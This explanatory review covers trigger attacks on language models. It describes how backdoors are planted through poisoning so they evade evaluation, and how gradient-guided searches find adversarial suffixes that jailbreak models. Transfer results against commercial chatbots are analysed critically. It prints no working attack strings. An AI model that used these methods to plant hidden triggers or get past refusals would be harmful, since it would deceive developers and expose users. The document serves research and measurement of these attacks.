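# Trigger attacks on large language models: planted backdoors, adversarial strings and their transfer between model families

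## What a trigger is and how attacks that use one are measured

A trigger is a piece of input that switches a large language model into behaviour it does not otherwise show. The trigger may be a word, a meaningless string of characters, a style of writing, or a circumstance such as the year given in the prompt. The behaviour may be trivial, such as switching from English to German, or something the model's maker tried to prevent, such as helping with a crime. Some triggers work because somebody tampered with the model, while attackers find others by searching for inputs that work on unmodified models.

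### Tokens, training and model families

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 32,000 entries. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Text that looks like one item to a reader can be several tokens to the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) used a trigger made of a single word between two marks, which came to five tokens. With 32,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 3 × 10²² strings of that length, too many to find a trigger by trying them all.

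The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network act on one another. Fine-tuning trains the model further on additional data to adapt it to a task or make it more useful in general. Safety training is fine-tuning that aims to make the model less harmful. Developers give the model good answers to imitate, or reward the answers that people prefer. The effect users notice most is refusal, when the model declines a dangerous request. A prompt that gets around such safeguards is called a jailbreak, and many triggers are jailbreaks.

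Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run it, retrain it and upload the altered copy. With a closed model, outsiders can only send prompts through the maker's service and read the answers. This makes experiments on closed models hard to interpret, because the maker may have patched the model against known strings without telling anyone, and unseen filters or instructions may affect the answers. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) discusses closed models only briefly for this reason.

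A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design and training lineage. Meta's Llama 2, for example, includes chat models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B).

Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot used repeatedly in experiments on trigger strings, has the architecture and initial weights of a Llama model but was trained to converse on the outputs of OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to its announcement, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), university researchers fine-tuned a base model from Meta's LLaMA family on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training the 13B version cost around $300. Version 1.5 starts from Llama 2 and uses about 125,000 conversations, according to LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card*. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation, and Vicuna is an informal case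 of it. LMSYS also warned that the first version had not had enough work on safety, so a high success rate against Vicuna is weaker evidence of a powerful attack than the same rate against a model with thorough safety training.

### A backdoor as a conditional rule

A backdoor is a hidden rule that somebody puts into a model on purpose: behave normally unless the trigger is present. Bullwinkel and colleagues write it like this:

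$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $T$ the trigger and $\theta$ the model's weights. The expression on the left is the probability that the model gives output $y$ after input $x$. If the input contains the trigger, the model follows the target distribution $p^t$, which is usually malicious. Otherwise, it follows its baseline distribution $p^b$. The same weights produce both behaviours, and the model file contains no line of code that checks for the trigger.

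Attackers usually plant a backdoor through training. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a general scheme in which the training data include both ordinary inputs with correct outputs and inputs containing the trigger with the output the attacker wants. Training reduces the error on both at once, so the model learns to link the trigger to the attacker's output and still handles ordinary inputs well. Adding harmful examples to training data in this way is called poisoning. An attacker who has the model's weights can also alter them directly.

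The lower line of the formula matters to the attacker as much as the upper one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who needs the backdoor to stay covert, and point out that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor because the bad behaviour appears only under very specific conditions. A model whose backdoor stays hidden until the trigger appears is called a sleeper agent.

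A trigger can be a property of the input rather than a specific string. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes planted triggers that consist of rare words, whole phrases, a particular sentence structure, a biblical style or a statement of the current year. When the trigger is a style or sentence structure, "$T \in x$" means that the input has that property, and a defender who looks for a suspicious word will find none.

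Real models also follow the rule less strictly than the formula suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the five-token trigger in several models and tried random subsets of its tokens. In the smallest model, a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma, a single token set off the backdoor roughly half the time. Llama 3.1 8B also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

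### Planted and found triggers

A planted trigger works because someone altered the training data or the weights to make the model respond to it. A found trigger is a string found by searching against a finished model that nobody tampered with. Meade and colleagues used a kind of search in which a program swaps tokens in the string and keeps the version that makes the model most likely to begin its answer by complying. Papers often call the resulting string an adversarial trigger or adversarial suffix.

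| | Planted trigger | Found trigger |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must have access to | The training data, the training process or the weights; later, only the input | A finished model to search against (its weights, for the search just described), then the input of the model under attack |
| Does the attacker alter the model? | Yes | No |
| Who knows the trigger? | The person who planted it, from the start | Nobody until the search succeeds, then whoever ran it |

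Papers use the word "trigger" in describing both planted backdoors and adversarial strings. They use "backdoor" almost as loosely. Liu and colleagues apply it to some attacks on clean models, in which the attacker contaminates the documents that a model consults or the examples in its prompt. Attackers also combine the two techniques. Liu and colleagues describe some who use search methods from jailbreaking to choose the string they will plant, because a well-chosen string needs fewer poisoned examples.

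Both kinds can look the same to a user, who enters an odd string and sees the model comply with a request it had just refused. Telling them apart requires trying the string on an untampered copy of the same model, which a user seldom has. Even people who planted the backdoor themselves can have trouble telling the two apart. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner for planted triggers on models with an insecure-code backdoor, and it returned one string that did not resemble the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. They treat the string as a loose variant of the planted trigger. It could also be a found trigger that would have worked without any backdoor, and the doubling alone does not show which it is.

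### Attack success rate and the measures that go with it

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts on which the trigger produces the behaviour the attacker wants:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{prompts with the trigger that produce the behaviour}}{\text{all test prompts with the trigger}}$$

The ASR alone can mislead, because the model may answer some harmful prompts without the trigger. Suppose a model answers 12 of 100 harmful prompts as they stand, and 40 once the tester appends a string. The ASR is 40%, but the model would have given about 12 of those answers anyway, so the string accounts for 28 percentage points. Meade and colleagues report this difference as the change in ASR (ΔASR) and count negative values as zero. ΔASR is a net figure. If the string also made the model refuse 2 of the 12 prompts it used to answer, then it made the model answer 30 others.

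The rate of harmful answers without a trigger is often well above zero. In Meade and colleagues' tests, Vicuna 7B gave harmful answers to an average of 12% of prompts across five prompt sets when no trigger was used, with rates from 2.5% to 35% depending on the set. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss another evaluation, with 160 prompts, in which the rate without any attack was 52% for Vicuna 7B and 31% for the 7B chat version of Llama 2. They read the prompts and found that many were harmless, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

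For planted triggers, the baseline is called the false trigger rate, which is the share of prompts without the trigger that still produce the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an effective backdoor as one with an ASR close to 1 and a false trigger rate close to 0. A backdoor with the rates in the invented example would be a poor one, because anyone who tested the model on a few dozen ordinary prompts would probably see the behaviour.

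Accuracy on clean inputs, or clean accuracy, has two meanings. In Zhao and colleagues' survey, it is the model's performance at its normal task when no trigger is present, for example how often it classifies a text correctly. Souly and colleagues, who planted a backdoor that switches the output from English to German, use it for the share of outputs that stay in the same language when no trigger is present, which equals one minus the false trigger rate. A model could score perfectly on this second measure and still have become much worse at its normal task, so they separately tested the general ability of some of their poisoned models.

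The same poisoning study reports near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when the input contains something similar but not identical to the trigger. A low score means that near misses often set off the backdoor. This makes the backdoor more likely to be discovered, and a defender may need only a rough guess at the trigger to expose it.

### Judges and repeated attempts

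Somebody has to decide whether an answer counts as a success. This judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or a second language model. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the judge recognises a share TPR of real successes (the true positive rate) and wrongly passes a share FPR of failures (the false positive rate), then the expected measurement, as Chouldechova and colleagues show, is

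$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

In their example, attacks succeed on exactly half the prompts for each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The expected ASR is 60% for the first model but 46% for the second, because the judge makes different errors on each. It recognizes 90% of real successes and counts 30% of failures as successes on the first model, while those rates are 76% and 16% on the second.

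Subtracting the baseline removes only part of the error. If the judge errs at the same rates with and without the string, the measured change is the true change multiplied by (TPR − FPR), which is 0.6 for both of these models. The 28 points in the earlier example would then be measured as about 17. The string may also change the judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that meaningless strings may push a model into confused output that judges mistake for compliance.

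The number of attempts can matter even more. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one attack on Llama 2 13B scored 89% and another 31%. The first had 392 tries at each prompt and kept the most promising answer, while the second had a single try. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 independent tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. They then tested Llama 2 7B without an attack string. They drew 50 answers to each unaltered prompt, choosing tokens with a lot of randomness, and counted a prompt as a success if any of the 50 answers succeeded. The ASR was 83%. An ASR from one try measures something different from an ASR from the best of many, so results are hard to compare when a paper doesn't state which it reports.

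### New prompts and new models

A trigger can carry over to new prompts on the same model, or to a different model. The word "universal", common in this literature, can suggest either kind of transfer.

Meade and colleagues tested whether adversarial strings work on new prompts and on new models. They searched for each string using 25 harmful instructions. To test new prompts, they kept the model fixed and tried the string on 25 instructions not used in the search, and on four other prompt sets with subjects such as hate speech. Success on these prompts suggests that the string weakens the model's refusal in general, rather than only for requests with particular wording. To test new models, they took strings made on one model or a small group of models and tried them on others.

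Only the second kind is transfer in the strict sense, where a trigger made on one model (the source) succeeds on a different model (the target). Chouldechova and colleagues separate direct attacks from transfer attacks in the same way. A high ASR on new prompts is no evidence of transfer, because a string can work on nearly every prompt given to its source model and have no effect on other models. Transfer also matters in practice for attacks on closed models, because an attacker who cannot download the target's weights can still search for a string on an open-weight model and try it on the target.

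There is little reason to expect a planted trigger string alone to transfer to a clean model, because the rule it activates is only in the altered model's weights. The backdoor itself may pass to another model, for instance when a developer distils the altered model into a student. Transfer then means that the original trigger also works on the student.

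## 2017 to 2023: From poisoned classifiers to strings that worked on commercial chatbots

Research on both planted and found triggers began with classifiers, models that sort an input into one of a few categories. Attacks on classifiers are easy to score because the output is a single label, which either matches the one the attacker wanted or doesn't. By the summer of 2023, researchers had extended the methods for finding triggers to chatbots, and strings made on small open-weight models also worked on ChatGPT and some other commercial systems.

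### Backdoors in image classifiers

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) brought the backdoor into deep learning. Training a large neural network was already expensive, so many users paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a pretrained network and adapted it. A dishonest supplier could return a network that passes the user's accuracy tests and misbehaves only on inputs that carry a certain mark. The user normally specifies the network's design, so the supplier cannot add a separate component to detect the mark and must train the ordinary weights to detect it. Gu and colleagues did this by poisoning the training data with marked copies of its images, each given a wrong label.

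They first tried this on images of handwritten digits, adding one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in a corner that is dark in every normal image. They tested the single-pixel attack on all 90 combinations of true digit and wrong label. Error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an untampered network, and at most 0.09% of the marked images did not get the intended wrong label. The user's own accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

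Their second test used American traffic signs. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and it was meant to make the networks read stop signs as speed-limit signs. They misread between 90.3% and 94.2% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the sticker. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the untampered network. Most of the stickers were edited into the images, but the researchers also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

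*BadNets* also includes an early test of whether a backdoor can survive retraining. A user downloads the American network, keeps the layers that pick out visual features, and retrains the final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the sticker. The sticker itself explains little of that gap, since it lowered the accuracy of a network without a backdoor by only 2.5 points. Gu and colleagues found that groups of neurons that responded only to the sticker in the American network still did so in the Swedish one. However, they counted any loss of accuracy as success, even if the network didn't give a wrong label chosen by the attacker. The abstract reports a larger drop of 25%, which seems to refer to a strengthened version of the backdoor that also reduced accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%.

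### Poisoned language models that survive fine-tuning

Developers who worked with text were even more dependent on downloads. They typically took a pre-trained model such as Google's BERT and fine-tuned it for a task of their own. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, asked whether an attacker who publishes poisoned weights could still control the model after the victim had fine-tuned it on clean data. The difficulty is that a network tends to lose what earlier training put into it when somebody trains it on something new. They state the attacker's problem as

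$$\theta_P = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_P(\mathrm{FT}(\theta))$$

Here $\mathrm{FT}$ stands for the victim's fine-tuning, and $\mathcal{L}_P$ is a loss, a number that gets smaller as the trigger works more reliably. The attacker wants weights $\theta_P$ that still contain a working backdoor after the victim has fine-tuned them. To solve this exactly, the attacker would have to work through the victim's fine-tuning for every candidate set of weights. Kurita and colleagues approximated the solution by penalizing changes that fine-tuning would tend to undo. They also gave the trigger words a starting meaning close to the label they wanted.

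The triggers were five rare words. The measure was the label flip rate, another name for the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of inputs outside the attacker's chosen category that the trigger makes the model assign to that category. In one setting the attackers had the victim's own training data, and in the other they had only data for a similar task, such as reviews from a different website.

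| Task and the label the attacker wants | Flip rate with no backdoor | Flip rate, attacker has the victim's data | Flip rate, attacker has similar data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: "positive" | 4.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive posts: "not toxic" | 7.3% | 100% | 96.7% to 100% |
| Spam emails: "not spam" | 0.4% | 57.8% | 60.5% |

On the reviews and the posts, the backdoor lowered normal performance by at most about one point. Spam was harder to attack, and reaching the 60.5% lowered the model's score on ordinary email from 99.0 to 68.8 out of 100, which a victim would notice. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam's repeated talk of drugs and quick riches is too strong a signal for a few odd words to outweigh.

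The backdoor's success also depended on how the victim fine-tuned the model. The figures above come from one common configuration. When the researchers fine-tuned with larger adjustments at each step and smaller batches, the flip rate on film reviews dropped from 100% to 63.1% for an attacker who had the victim's data, and to between 50.0% and 55.8% for one who didn't. An attacker who publishes weights can't control these settings, so the perfect scores don't show what will happen to most victims.

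A trigger can also be an ordinary name. Kurita and colleagues ran another test with the names of five technology companies, including Nvidia and Airbnb, and again got a flip rate of 100%. Anyone who fine-tuned those weights to judge reviews would have had a classifier that labeled negative reviews as positive if they mentioned one of the companies.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) classes this attack as task-specific, because the backdoor survives fine-tuning for the kind of task the attacker prepared it for. The backdoor did not transfer from one model to another. The researchers got similar results on a second model, XLNet, but only by poisoning its weights too.

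### Strings found by search

Kurita and colleagues compared their attack with one published the year before, in which the attacker looks for a trigger without changing the model's weights. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen output when placed before or after any input from a dataset. They called these triggers "universal" because the same sequence is used for every input.

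Such a search is hard because text is discrete. An attacker trying to fool an image classifier can make a pixel slightly redder, check whether the classifier's confidence has dropped, and continue in that direction. Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* notes that there is no gradual path from the word "pancake" to the word "rutabaga". Trying every word is too slow, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a ten-token string has about 320,000 neighbours that differ from it in a single token, and the model must be run on each one.

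Gradients cut this down. The model represents each token as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that can be changed by small amounts. The gradient shows how much the attacker's loss would rise or fall if each number changed slightly. A program can calculate the gradient for the whole string with little more computation than running the model once or twice, then use simple arithmetic to estimate the effect of every possible token swap. These estimates are rough because the gradient describes only small changes, while a swap replaces the whole embedding. The program therefore uses them to choose a shortlist of strings, runs the model on each and keeps the one that does best. This method requires access to the model's weights.

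Wallace and colleagues tested their search on several tasks and held some models out to see whether the triggers would transfer to them. In one task, a model had to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers made triggers using two models and tried them on a third. Adding a single ordinary word in front of the second sentence cut the third model's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5% on pairs where the second sentence does follow. The researchers explained that all three models had picked up the same shortcut from the same dataset, in which that word was the strongest statistical sign of a contradiction.

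Transfer was less consistent when the task was to answer a question from a paragraph of text. The trigger contained a false answer, and Wallace and colleagues counted a success only if the model returned exactly that answer. On the source model, the triggers worked on 32% to 48% of questions, depending on the type of question. On three other models, they worked on 4% to 50%. One of these models was more vulnerable than the source to the trigger for "why" questions (49.7% against 31.6%) but almost immune to the one for "who" questions (4.2% against 48.3%). The 72% success rate on "why" questions given in the abstract seems to be for a shortened trigger that the researchers found by querying the model under attack, so it does not measure transfer alone.

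The experiment closest to later work on chatbots used GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI. Wallace and colleagues used the 117-million-parameter version to make a nonsensical string, then read 100 of the texts that the model generated after it, 63% of which contained an explicitly racist statement. With the same string, the figure for the 345-million-parameter version was 58%. As a control, they prompted the model with only the one word from the string that named a group of people, and 2% of the texts were explicitly racist. Both versions belong to one model family, so the result is only weak evidence about models from different developers. GPT-2 also lacked the safety training that later chatbots received, so the string had no refusals to overcome.

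Researchers later studied why this string worked. According to Science News, Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard University and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the string's tokens and compared the result with ordinary sentences. The average was closer to racist prompts than to sentences about topics such as climate change. Although the string looks like nonsense to a reader, the model's calculations start from nearly the same place as they would for an openly racist prompt.

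In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used a variant of the same search to study models rather than attack them. They tested what BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, had learned in pre-training, before any fine-tuning. Both models can fill in blanks, so the researchers took a film review, added a blank and a few tokens found by the search, and checked whether the model's preferred words for the blank went with praise or criticism. RoBERTa classified 91.4% of reviews correctly this way, against 85.2% with a prompt the researchers wrote themselves. For BERT the figures were 82.3% and 63.2%. On a test of factual knowledge, BERT answered correctly 43.3% of the time with prompts found by the search, against 34.1% with the best earlier single prompts. Many of the best prompts were ungrammatical, and no person would have thought of them.

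Shin and colleagues ran a separate search for each model, so their results don't show whether strings transfer between models. The results do show that a model can have abilities that appear only when it is given strange inputs. Their program became the starting point for the attack on chatbots.

### The 2023 attack: what the search aims at

People had been writing jailbreaks by hand since soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but automatic search at first failed to produce reliable attacks on models with safety training, according to work from earlier in 2023 cited in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Zou, Wang and colleagues surmise that this was partly because earlier attacks on language models had focused on simpler problems, such as fooling text classifiers. Confusing a classifier with a string of gibberish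 is less significant than using one to get a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse, because the string changes the text that the classifier is supposed to judge. Chatbots capable of giving useful answers to such requests were also new.

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had been attacking Meta's open-weight chatbot when one member, Zifan Wang, decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, a closed model. The team was surprised that it worked.

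The search needs a number to make smaller. The obvious choice would be a loss that measures how far the model is from writing some particular harmful answer. But a request has many possible answers, and the model might never phrase one in exactly the words the attacker picked. A string tuned to one answer would also be of no use for other requests. Zou and colleagues aimed at the opening of the reply instead, a short phrase in which the model agrees and restates what the user asked for. If $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input, including the attacker's string, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ is the desired opening, $H$ tokens long, the loss is

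$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\right) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1}\right)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reply begins with the agreeable phrase. Suppose the phrase has four tokens, and the model assigns each a probability of 1/2 given the tokens before it. The whole phrase then has a probability of 1/16, and the loss is about 2.8. If a better string raises each token's probability to 0.9, the probability of the phrase rises to about 66% and the loss falls to 0.4.

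The formula does not measure harm, so the attack relies on what models usually do after such an opening. Each new token depends partly on the reply so far, and text that begins by agreeing to a request rarely goes on to refuse it. Zou and colleagues describe the model as switching into a kind of "mode". Still, a low loss does not guarantee a harmful answer. The researchers counted a reply as a success if it made a reasonable attempt to do what the request asked, which sometimes took human judgement to decide.

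To find a string that works on many requests, the attack searches for one that lowers the total loss over 25 harmful requests. The search is close to AutoPrompt's. The main difference is that it considers swaps anywhere in the string at each step, while AutoPrompt picks one position in advance.

They first tested the strings on the model they had used to find them. On Vicuna 7B, a single string from the new search succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests, and so did one from AutoPrompt, an older search method. On the 7B chat version of Llama 2, the new search succeeded 84% of the time and AutoPrompt 35%. Vicuna, with its thin safety training, was too easy a target to show which method is better, but it was important as a source model.

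### The results on commercial models

For the transfer test, Zou and colleagues made two strings using the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna. They made a third using those two models and two sizes of Guanaco, another open-weight chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA. They added the strings to 388 harmful requests and sent the combined prompts to five closed models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 (in fact Claude Instant 1) and Claude 2, and Google's PaLM-2.

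| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna strings | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The string made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| The three strings joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
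| Any success among these four strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the table date from March 2023, and all three companies have long since replaced every model listed. The percentages measure how these models behaved in mid-2023 and don't show how chatbots behave in 2026.

The rows for single strings give the best evidence of transfer. The better Vicuna string raised GPT-3.5's compliance from 1.8% of requests to 34.3%, a change of 32.5 points, and GPT-4's from 8.0% to 34.5%, a change of 26.5 points. Choosing the better of two strings after seeing the results inflates these figures slightly. Even so, the string clearly transferred, since it worked on about a third of new requests although nobody had searched against either model and its makers had no access to their weights.

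The table also shows that transfer failed on Claude 2, which complied with at most 7 of the 388 requests (1.8%) with any single string. Claude 1 rarely complied with requests that included the Vicuna strings, but it complied with 37.6% of requests that included the string made on Vicuna and Guanaco together. Two strings from the same search can differ more than tenfold on one target, so a low score for one string is weak evidence that a model is safe from others. Zou and colleagues did show a harmful answer from Claude 2, but to get it they first had to prompt the model with a word game they had written by hand.

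The strings succeeded nearly 100% of the time on several open-weight models that had played no part in the search, but much less often on ChatGLM-6B. Some of the high success rates are weak evidence that the strings had an effect. Pythia 12B, for example, complied almost every time when the researchers only told it to begin by agreeing, so there were few refusals for the strings to remove.

### What happens when any success counts

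The last row of the table has the most striking numbers, but it measures something different from the rows above it. For each request, the researchers tried the strings one after another until one worked, so a request counts as a failure only if every string failed.

Like repeated tries at one prompt, this way of counting raises the total even when no string is any good by itself. Take three strings that each succeed on 35% of requests, independently of one another. Each one fails 65% of the time, so the share of requests on which at least one succeeds is

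$$1 - (1 - 0.35)^3 = 1 - 0.65^3 \approx 0.73$$

The best available string works on about one request in three, though a reader who sees only the 73% might think one works on nearly three in four.

The strings in the table did not succeed or fail independently. On GPT-4, the better Vicuna string failed on 65.5% of requests, the Vicuna and Guanaco string on 70.9% and the joined string on 75.8%. If those failures had been independent, all three strings would have failed together on 35% of requests, and the any-success rate would have been at least 65%. The actual rate was 46.9%, so the strings must often have succeeded on the same requests, presumably those that GPT-4 was least likely to refuse. On GPT-3.5, the joined string alone reached 79.6%, so trying the others added only seven points.

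An attacker with several strings will try them all, so the any-success rate is the better guide to what they could have obtained. The single-string rates show whether strings transfer from one model to another. The any-success row also lacks a proper baseline, because it allows four tries per request while the row with nothing added records only one. A fair comparison would have tried four harmless additions to each request, to measure how often a model complies merely because the wording has changed.

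PaLM-2 was also at a disadvantage because the researchers drew eight replies from it to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. They switched off the randomness in the GPT and Claude models, which then give the same reply every time, but left it on for PaLM-2 because they had noticed that its default settings produced more harmful answers. If every reply had the same independent chance of being harmful, a chance of less than 5% would produce the 31.7% in the table. In the last row, PaLM-2 could give up to 32 replies to a request before the attack counted as a failure. With these extra chances, PaLM-2's results are not comparable with the others, and its 66.0% does not mean that it was easier to attack than GPT-4.

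The paper's text and its table also disagree. The introduction gives success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A later overview gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, but the table gives 86.6% and 46.9%. The difference for GPT-4 is 26 of the 388 requests, enough to change whether the attack worked on more than half of them. The table is the safer source because it breaks the results down by string.

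### Why the strings might have transferred

Zou and colleagues conjecture that the GPT results reflect Vicuna's training on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes Vicuna in some sense a distilled copy of GPT-3.5. In research on image classifiers, attacks transfer much better between a distilled model and its teacher than between unrelated models. A string that exploits a quirk of Vicuna might therefore work on ChatGPT because Vicuna inherited the quirk from it. If so, the newer models in the table, such as Claude 2, may have resisted attack only because they were less closely related to Vicuna, rather than because their safety training was better.

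The scores for the Vicuna strings partly fit the conjecture. They were high on GPT-3.5 and close to zero on both Claude models. But PaLM-2 complied with 31.7% of requests, though Vicuna's makers had not trained it on PaLM-2's outputs. The eight replies per prompt may account for some of that. The table cannot isolate the effect of distillation, because the five targets also differed in their safety training and perhaps in their filters. Zou and colleagues noticed what looked like a filter on incoming text in Claude's chat interface, and thought it might have lowered the success rate there. To test the conjecture directly, they proposed distilling Claude or GPT-4 into a small model, making strings on that model, and checking whether they work better on the teacher.

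Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, one of the paper's co-authors, gave a broader explanation in a talk that August. According to Science News, he said that all of these models train on large chunks of the internet, and that in this sense they are "the same kinds of models". Wallace and colleagues had found something similar on a small scale, in classifiers that learned the same shortcuts from the same dataset. Shared web text could explain why the strings had some effect on models from Google and Anthropic, while distillation could explain why they had a larger effect on OpenAI's. The 2023 data could not settle these explanations, and Meade and colleagues, among others, later tested the transfer claim itself more widely.

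### Disclosure and the companies' response

Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Metz (2023), reporting in the *New York Times* on 27 July, the day the paper was released, wrote that the researchers had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earlier that week. The researchers published their code and some of the strings, but held others back to limit misuse. They defended publishing by arguing that the method was simple, that similar ones were already in print, and that any determined team would have found it. They thought the immediate harm was small because hand-written jailbreaks were already circulating widely, but expected the risk to grow as models began to act on their own.

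None of the companies disputed the finding. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told the *New York Times* that the company was researching ways to block such attacks and that "there is more work to be done". OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it was working to make its models more robust. Google said it had built important guardrails into its chatbot Bard and would continue to improve them. The paper also added to a dispute about open-weight models, which had intensified when Meta decided to let anyone use its technology. The attack required access to some model's weights, and strings built using freely available weights had also worked on systems whose makers kept theirs secret.

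The developers later updated their chatbots so that the published strings no longer worked, according to Science News. Zou and colleagues had written on the project's website that some of the exact strings would probably stop working, but that it was unclear whether providers could ever fix the underlying problem. Companies can block known strings, but the search can produce new ones indefinitely. Zico Kolter, another co-author, told Metz that there was "no obvious solution". Within weeks, other researchers had proposed filters that detect such strings by their garbled text, and by late October another team had made readable strings that got past these filters.

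## 2024 to 2026: How far trigger strings transfer between model families, and why

An adversarial string that works well on the model it was made on often keeps part of its effect on close relatives of that model, but it usually loses most of it on models from other developers. The strings that Zou and colleagues made in 2023 worked on several commercial chatbots, and many people concluded that a string found on one model would work on most others. Researchers have since tested such strings on many more models.

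### A test on thirteen open models

In April 2024, Meade and colleagues repeated the 2023 search and tried the resulting strings on 13 open-weight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. (They later retitled their paper *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.) They used three groups of source models that had produced successful strings in 2023: Vicuna 7B alone, both sizes of Vicuna, and both sizes of Vicuna plus both sizes of Guanaco. The search can produce strings of very different quality from the same models, so they made three strings for each group and averaged the results.

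Meade and colleagues also measured success differently. By their account, the 2023 work counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", so a confused or irrelevant answer could pass. They instead used Llama Guard, a language model trained to label harmful text, and subtracted each model's baseline rate.

The average gain was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and the chatbot Starling-7B-beta. Strings from two of the three groups had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and strings made only on Vicuna also affected Guanaco 7B. The researchers tested with the same 25 requests they had used in the search, so unfamiliar requests can't explain the failures.

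The zero on Llama 2 is surprising because Vicuna 1.5, the version used, starts from the same base model as Meta's Llama 2 chatbot. The two therefore share an architecture, a vocabulary and all of their pre-training. They differ only in their later training, which was enough to stop the strings from working.

Meade and colleagues then searched for strings directly on Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models, using one model or two at a time. These strings didn't transfer consistently either, and strings made on one size of Llama 2 failed on the other. But many of them hardly worked even on the models they were made on. Strings made on Llama 2 13B raised that model's rate of harmful answers by an average of only four percentage points. Of three strings made on both sizes together, two produced no harmful answers from either. A string that fails on its source model has no effect to transfer, so the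 failure between the two sizes may only show that good strings are hard to find on Llama 2.

The strings transferred much more easily to new requests on the same model. On four models that were easy to attack, they raised the success rate more for 25 requests the search had not used than for the 25 it had. They also worked on requests about quite different subjects, such as hate speech.

### Learning to refuse and learning to resist

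Developers had trained the models that resisted, the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling chatbots, on preferences between possible answers, while the other seven models had only learned to imitate sample answers. Meade and colleagues suspected that imitation teaches a model to refuse without making it robust to attack.

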